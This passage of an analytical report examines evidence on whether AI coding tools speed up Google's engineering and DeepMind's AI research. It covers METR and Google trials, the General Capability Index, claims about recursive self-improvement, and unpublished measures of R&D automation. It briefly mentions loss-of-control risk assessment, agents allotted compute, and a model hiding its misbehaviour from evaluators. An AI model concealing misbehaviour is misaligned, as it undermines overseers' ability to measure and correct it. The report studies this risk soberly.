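| METR, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| METR from August 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| METR from August 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Google's result and METR's first result differ by about 2.6 standard errors on a logarithmic scale, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Familiarity with the code is a better explanation, since an AI suggestion is less likely to save a search for someone who already knows the project. METR's times, unlike Google's, also included changes made after review, so they cover any tidying that AI's working code needed.

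METR's developers had the newer models, so model strength doesn't explain the difference, but the way people used the tools might. Code completion and Smart Paste offer suggestions without a request, and an engineer can ignore a bad one in a second or two. METR's developers used tools such as the Cursor editor, in which a programmer may write a request, wait, read a long answer and then discard it. Google had also trained its completion model on its own code, which should have helped it follow the company's conventions. Neither trial varied these factors separately, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

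Both of the follow-up's intervals include zero, but the returning developers' change from 19% more time to 18% less is more than two standard errors if one treats the two samples as independent. The samples aren't quite independent, because the 10 returning developers had also taken part in the first trial. The change is still decent evidence that AI had become more helpful to people like them.

METR considers the follow-up only very weak evidence about the size of the improvement. METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers more reluctant to work without AI. Some were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use it, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the hard ones, the results understate the average time without AI, and therefore the time AI saves. One developer admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that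 would take 20 by hand, for fear of having to do them without it. METR nevertheless concludes in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that newer models probably do make developers materially faster.

### Review, rework and waiting

The dilution formula assumes that AI doesn't change how long engineers spend on the rest of their work. If review takes 10% of working time and AI-written code makes it take 20% longer, the extra review takes 2% of the week and reduces a saving of 6.3% to 4.3%.

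Surveys suggest that AI shifts some of engineers' time from writing code to reviewing it, though perhaps only modestly. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed engineers twice about how AI had changed their work. About 80% said they spent less time writing code. On average, engineers reported spending more time only on code review, and the increase was small. The true increase may be larger, because engineers don't always think of checking an AI's suggestion as review or testing.

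The same paper cites a log-based study in which core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and produced 19% less of their own. The extra checking often falls to someone other than the person who saves time, so a team's most experienced engineers can lose time even when most of the team correctly reports working faster. This pattern fits the complaints about review from Google's engineers.

Some AI output also goes unused. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes an 11-hour run in which an agent looked for ways to speed up Google's open-source toolkit for building agents. Two optimizations shipped, and people rejected four in review. The two that shipped cut the time to prepare a long session by about 40% and sped up the toolkit's initial loading by 21%. The run was clearly worthwhile, but someone had to read and understand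 all six changes to get those two.

The wait for code review can grow faster than the amount of code. In the simplest model of a queue, a change waits ρ/(1 − ρ) times as long as one review takes, where ρ is the fraction of time that reviewers are busy. At 80%, the wait is four times the length of a review. If engineers submit 10% more changes, reviewers are busy 88% of the time and the wait rises to more than seven times the length of a review. Google's reviewers can shorten the queue by putting reviews first, but then they have less time for their own code. The migration teams that deliberately slowed down to suit their reviewers had already reached the limit of their reviewers' time. A better coding model wouldn't shorten the wait by itself, but faster builds and automatic approvals would help.

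### Agents, parallel work and new projects

The strongest reason to expect a larger effect is that engineers now have agents, which Google's trial didn't test. The results for METR's returning developers suggest that better tools help even people who know their code well.

Agents also let an engineer work on several tasks at once, which can raise output a good deal without shortening any task. Suppose three agents each need an hour for a task, and each task needs 20 minutes of the engineer's attention. The engineer finishes three tasks in an hour, though each one still takes the full hour. This is why METR found it hard to time developers who ran several agents at once. The overnight run by Weale and colleagues is an extreme case, since the agent worked while nobody was watching.

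The formula also assumes a fixed amount of work, but people do more work when it takes less effort. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in two Chrome releases in June 2026 with help from its internal AI tools, compared with 1,036 in the previous 23 releases, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Google* (2026). That is about 12 times as many per release. AI can also find flaws that people had missed, and Google may have put more engineers on the job, so the increase doesn't mean that engineers fixed each bug 12 times as fast. But it looks like this work would have waited, or never happened, without AI.

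Extra work of this kind is usually worth less per task than what people were already doing. Suppose a bug takes 20 hours to fix by hand or two with AI, and fixing it is worth as much as three hours of an engineer's normal work. Nobody would have fixed it by hand. With AI, the fix is 10 times as fast, but the engineer produces only 1.5 times as much value as in two hours of normal work.

This may be one reason people report larger gains in speed than in value. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), respondents reported a median speedup of 3 times but a median increase in the value of their work of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. They put the increase in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. METR has doubts about the size of these estimates. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew how badly developers had misjudged AI's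 effect in the first trial.

Other self-reports are much lower. Respondents in *Knowledge Activation* estimated that they saved 2.6 hours a week on average, or 6.5% of a 40-hour week, which is a speed factor of 1.07. The two groups may use AI very differently, but a range from 1.07 to 3 is too wide to help much in estimating the effect at Google.

The 10% figure from 2025 is probably too low for Google in late 2026. The tools have improved, and agents can work in parallel and take on jobs that previously weren't worth an engineer's time. The extra review and waiting will probably offset only part of the gain. But Google hasn't shown that its engineering as a whole is anywhere near twice as fast. If coding takes up 53% of engineering time, doubling the overall speed would require AI to remove about 94% of coding time without adding work elsewhere, or to save a lot of time on meetings, planning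 and review as well.

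## Has AI coding sped up Google's AI development?

In October 2026 Google DeepMind concluded that AI had not significantly sped up its research as a whole. In late November its head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reportedly called AI's help in building new models a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Both statements could be true.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes the October assessment in a chapter about the risk of people losing control of AI. The assessment found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. It also found that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved.

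"End-to-end" means the whole process, of which coding is only a part. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Faster coding mostly helps with designing experiments. A large experiment may then occupy thousands of chips for days, however quickly someone wrote the code. As in ordinary engineering, the whole process therefore speeds up less than the coding does, and in AI research waiting for chips reduces the gain further.

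AI can sometimes shorten the experiments themselves. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AlphaEvolve, a Google coding agent, sped up a key part of Gemini's software by 23% in 2025, which cut total training time by about 1%. A 23% gain in speed is a 19% cut in time, so that part must have taken only about 5% of training time. AI did improve AI development here, but Google would need many such improvements to make its research noticeably faster.

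### How the General Capability Index works

Google measures the overall pace with its General Capability Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. A single benchmark is of little use for tracking progress over years, because results stop rising once models get nearly everything right.

A common way to build such an index comes from the statistics of exams. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D, and the model's expected result is

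expected result = 1/(1 + e^−(C − D))

A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get 50%. If its capability is three points higher, it should get 95%, and if it is three points lower, 5%. A program then looks for the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results.

Suppose an old model gets 50% on an easy benchmark, and a newer model gets 95% on it and 50% on a hard benchmark. The newer model is three points more capable than the old one, and the hard benchmark is three points more difficult than the easy one. If a third model gets 95% on the hard benchmark, it is another three points ahead, even though it would score only slightly higher than the second model on the easy benchmark. The index can cover a long period as long as neighbouring models share some benchmarks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, uses a public index of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities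 Index, which covers more than 40 benchmarks.

Google's index has risen steadily by about 0.1 points a month. The size of a point is arbitrary, so a change in this rate is more informative than the rate itself. If research had gone twice as fast for a year, the index would have ended that year 1.2 points above the old trend, equal to an extra year of progress, and Google would almost certainly have noticed.

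Argon scored above the line. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google credits this to more computing power and organizational investment, not to AI speeding up the research.

Argon also did well on an outside index. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives it a score of 53, 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview but only 12 above Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is from Google's smaller class of models. These points can't be converted into Google's, but the two gaps show that the size of the apparent jump depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. Argon also produced an average of 62,000 output tokens per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached the same score with 27,000. Models often do better when they work longer on each task, so some of Argon's score may come from using more compute on its answers. That would raise its score even if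 the research behind it had not sped up.

### Could the index detect a modest speed-up?

If AI made DeepMind's research 10% faster, the same gain Pichai estimated for engineering in 2025, the index would rise by 0.11 points a month instead of 0.10. After a year, it would be 0.12 points above the old trend, or about five weeks of normal progress. That gap would be easy to miss because models differ from the trend for many other reasons, such as their size.

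How easily Google could detect a speed-up depends on how much the scores scatter around the trend line. If it tested six models spread evenly over a year, and their scores typically missed the line by 0.2 points (an assumed figure), the slope would have a standard error of about 0.02 and a 95% interval extending 0.04 points either way. Only a speed-up of around 40% or more would then be clear. Detecting a 10% speed-up would take almost three years at the same rate of releases, and the AI tools would be very different by then. With half as much scatter, Google could detect a 20% speed-up within the year, but still not a 10% one.

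So the index is good evidence against a large acceleration but very little evidence for or against a small one. It is also a poor guide to the most recent changes, because Argon's score could be a one-off jump, the start of a steeper slope or ordinary scatter, and one model's score isn't enough to tell which. Scores for the three Gemini 4 models that followed Argon would help.

Some research progress doesn't affect the index. When AI helps engineers make a model cheaper to train, as AlphaEvolve did, the index rises only if Google spends the savings on a better model.

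### A steady slope with growing inputs

The bigger difficulty is that Google keeps putting more into its research. Alphabet plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). A steady slope doesn't show what AI contributed unless we know what the slope would have been without AI. The three cases below use invented numbers and all produce the same graph.

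| What happens | Slope without AI's help | AI's effect | Observed slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| More compute sustains progress and AI adds nothing | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| The easy improvements run out and AI makes up for it | 0.08 | +0.02 | 0.10 |
| More compute should speed up progress, but bad AI code causes rework | 0.12 | −0.02 | 0.10 |

In the middle case, AI has made research 25% faster than it would have been, but the index doesn't show the gain. This case is plausible because in many fields later improvements take more work than earlier ones, and a laboratory may need better tools just to keep up its old pace. But the index is equally compatible with AI having no effect or a harmful one.

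Google's finding is about whether progress is faster than before. This is a sensible measure for the risk Google was assessing, since people have less time to react only if progress speeds up. It is less useful for judging how much AI helps the researchers.

The explanation for Argon's high score has the same weakness. Extra compute is a plausible cause because training a model with more compute usually makes it better. To test this, Google could estimate how much the index normally rises when compute doubles, then subtract the rise that Argon's extra compute should have produced. The rest would be due to research, staff, AI tools or luck. "Organizational investment" is much harder to subtract, particularly if it includes building tools and workflows for agents.

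Spending on compute is also partly spending on automation by AI, because agents need chips to run on and to run experiments. Efrati reports in *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’* that DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, called recursive self-improvement (RSI), meaning AI that builds better AI, a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the industry's spending. If agents use some of those chips to run useful experiments, it isn't obvious whether to credit the chips or the agents.

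### How much do agents do alone?

Google counted pull requests, the equivalent of changelists, for the finding on partial automation. Coding agents made 7.5% of them without human help in April 2026 and 11.9% in September. Over the same months, the share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% to 91%, according to The News International, which puts the threshold for heavy involvement at nearly 75%. That is a share of changes, so it isn't the same measure as the 75% AI share of code.

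The News International also reports that around 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. This is almost certainly the remainder after the agents' 11.9% (100 − 11.9 = 88.1). The figure could mean 88% of all code changes or 88% of the 91% with heavy AI involvement, because The News International applies it to code changes in general but gives it right after the 91% figure.

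The 11.9% and 88% figures are consistent only if they cover the same group of changes, which is probably all pull requests. If agents alone made 11.9% of all changes, they made about 13% of the AI-heavy ones, and people were involved in the other 87%, not 88%. If both figures instead cover only AI-heavy changes, the September level would hardly change, but the growth would be very different.

| What the agent-only percentages are shares of | Agents alone, April | Agents alone, September | Growth |
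|---|---|---|---|
| All changes | 7.5% of all changes | 11.9% of all changes | 1.6 times |
| AI-heavy changes only | 3.3% of all changes | 10.8% of all changes | 3.3 times |

If the percentages cover all changes, AI-heavy changes that also involved a person rose from about 36% to 79% of the total. The overall share of AI-heavy changes grew by 47 percentage points, of which agents working alone account for fewer than five. The growth in those months came mainly from people at DeepMind using AI more, and much less from AI replacing them.

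Neither the 88% nor the agents' 11.9% can be converted into time saved, because both count changes regardless of how much work each one took. A change that a person mostly wrote would count toward the 88% the same as one where a person sent an agent two short corrections while it did five hours' worth of programming, so the figure doesn't measure the share of work that people still do. The 11.9% may overstate the agents' share of the work, because they probably work alone mostly on easy changes, such as the one-line edits common in the move to Arm processors.

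The trend is uncertain as well, since Google gives figures for only two dates. The agent-only share of all changes will reach half in the spring of 2030 if it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each month, or around the start of 2028 if it keeps growing by the same proportion.

Google's assessment also draws on an engineering test with 74 tasks, 1,389 agent runs and a survey of twelve research leaders. With 74 tasks, a success rate near 50% would have a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 11 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a weak agent from a strong one, but often not to distinguish successive versions of a model. Chan and colleagues add that benchmarks focus mainly on software engineering, and much less on producing and prioritizing research ideas. An agent could pass every engineering task and still be poor at deciding which experiments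 should get large amounts of computing power.

A set of 1,389 runs can give much more precise percentages than the answers of twelve research leaders, to within about three points if the runs are independent. But each run is one piece of work, and its success doesn't show whether the whole project finished sooner. Research leaders can judge whole projects because they know how long similar ones used to take, and these twelve may be most of the people at DeepMind who can do so. Their judgements could still be wrong, as the developers in METR's first trial believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

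### What did Kavukcuoglu claim?

Kavukcuoglu, who became head of DeepMind in August 2026, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International. The *Financial Times* published its interview with him on 29 November, after Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

The journalists may have made that claim stronger. Faisal points out that the interview doesn't quote Kavukcuoglu using the words "recursive self-improvement" and gives no figure for how much it helped. In a more cautious Taiwanese account, *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良*, 羅 (2026) writes only that the better models and faster releases are related to progress in self-improvement.

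People also use the term for very different things. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (January 2026) applied it to models that keep learning after training. Efrati uses it for AI that can automatically create better versions of itself. 羅 requires only that AI helps develop models, for example by writing code, designing experiments or analysing test results, and that the improved model then helps in the next round. By 羅's definition, any laboratory whose researchers use a good coding agent is already doing it.

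Kavukcuoglu doesn't seem to have meant a process that runs without people. In a podcast DeepMind released ten days before the interview, he said the laboratory was still far from a complete cycle of self-improvement, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026). This agrees with the safety report's finding that people remain involved.

In the same podcast, he said that agents now control part of the compute for developing the next generations of Gemini. According to *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026), they choose which experiments to run and manage the budget for them. This could matter more than faster coding if chips are the bottleneck, because choosing better experiments produces more knowledge from the same chips, while only writing code faster lengthens the queue for them. But these experiments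 are for future models, so they can't explain much of Gemini 4's improvement.

### Can both statements be true?

Timing explains little of the difference. The safety report came out in October and its latest data on code changes are from September, so AI could have become more helpful since then. But Neon, the last of the four models, appeared only five weeks after Argon. Much of the work on all four must have happened before or during the period Google assessed.

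The choice of models explains a little more of the difference. The report assessed Argon, while Kavukcuoglu was also talking about the three later models and how quickly Google released them. Google released all four within five weeks, but Argon was its first model above the Flash class in over seven months, according to Artificial Analysis. Counting from the previous release, the four average roughly one every two months or more. They also make different trade-offs between speed and depth, and a company can release several variants in quick succession without having learned anything faster.

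The most convincing explanation is that the two statements use different baselines. The safety report compares the current rate of progress with past rates. An executive who calls something a major factor is more likely comparing current progress with what would have happened without it. In the invented case where AI raises the slope from 0.08 to 0.10, AI accounts for a fifth of all progress. Kavukcuoglu could fairly call that a major factor even if Google correctly reported that the index shows no acceleration.

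Each statement also gave its audience the more reassuring answer. A finding of rapid self-improvement would be alarming in a safety report. In the interview, Kavukcuoglu was defending a laboratory whose parent company had lost about half a trillion dollars of market value in one day in October over worries about AI spending, as Faisal describes. This doesn't make either statement false, but it is a reason to give more weight to the measurements than to words like "significant" and "major".

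The safety report deserves more weight because it is based on a measured trend, while the interview contains no numbers. A 10% or 20% speed-up from AI would easily fit both statements. A doubling would fit the index only if DeepMind's progress would otherwise have slowed to half its usual rate, which seems unlikely while its compute was growing.

### What has Google not published?

Chan and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organization GovAI, propose measures that companies could use to track how far AI has automated their research. Google has published some information on several of these measures.

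| Proposed measure | Public information from Google |
|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research and development tasks | The 74-task engineering test |
| Randomized comparisons of people and AI | Trials on software engineering, such as the one with 96 engineers, but apparently none on AI research |
| Staff surveys | The survey of twelve research leaders, and wider surveys of engineers |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Agents choose some experiments, but there is no figure for how many |
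| How researchers spend their time | Apparently none |
| Number of researchers | Apparently no regular figures for AI research |
| How the company divides its compute | Agents control a share of undisclosed size |
| Capital's share of research spending | Total infrastructure spending, without a separate figure for AI research |

Chan and colleagues consider several of the missing measures relatively straightforward to collect: the number of researchers, the division of compute and capital's share of spending. Google must already know how many researchers it employs and how it allocates its chips. Randomized trials take far more effort, yet Google has run several on its engineering tools.

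Data on how researchers spend their time would be especially useful because they would show how much of AI development faster coding can affect. Collecting these data every few months would also show whether the hours saved go into new ideas or into checking what agents wrote.

Capital's share is the part of research spending that goes to things like chips instead of salaries. It should rise if agents are replacing researchers, but it also rises when a company buys more chips to train a larger model. A rise therefore isn't enough to identify automation unless the company also reports what the chips are for, so Chan and colleagues recommend using the measures together.

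They also want companies to compare their progress in automating safety research and capabilities research. Safety research may be harder to speed up because safety is harder to measure, especially if a model hides its misbehaviour. A single percentage for all code changes could stay the same even if agents took over much of one kind of work and little of the other.

A randomized study at DeepMind could estimate more directly how much AI speeds up research. Google could give randomly chosen research teams early access to a new agent and hold every team's compute fixed for a few months. Independent researchers could then judge each team's results without knowing which teams had the agent. The estimate would be rough because there would be few teams and their projects would differ, but unlike the index, the study would compare research done with more and less AI over the same period.

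Google may have good commercial reasons to keep some of these numbers private, since competitors would like to know how it divides its compute. Chan and colleagues suggest sharing sensitive measures only with outside auditors or key government officials, or publishing them as industry-wide totals.
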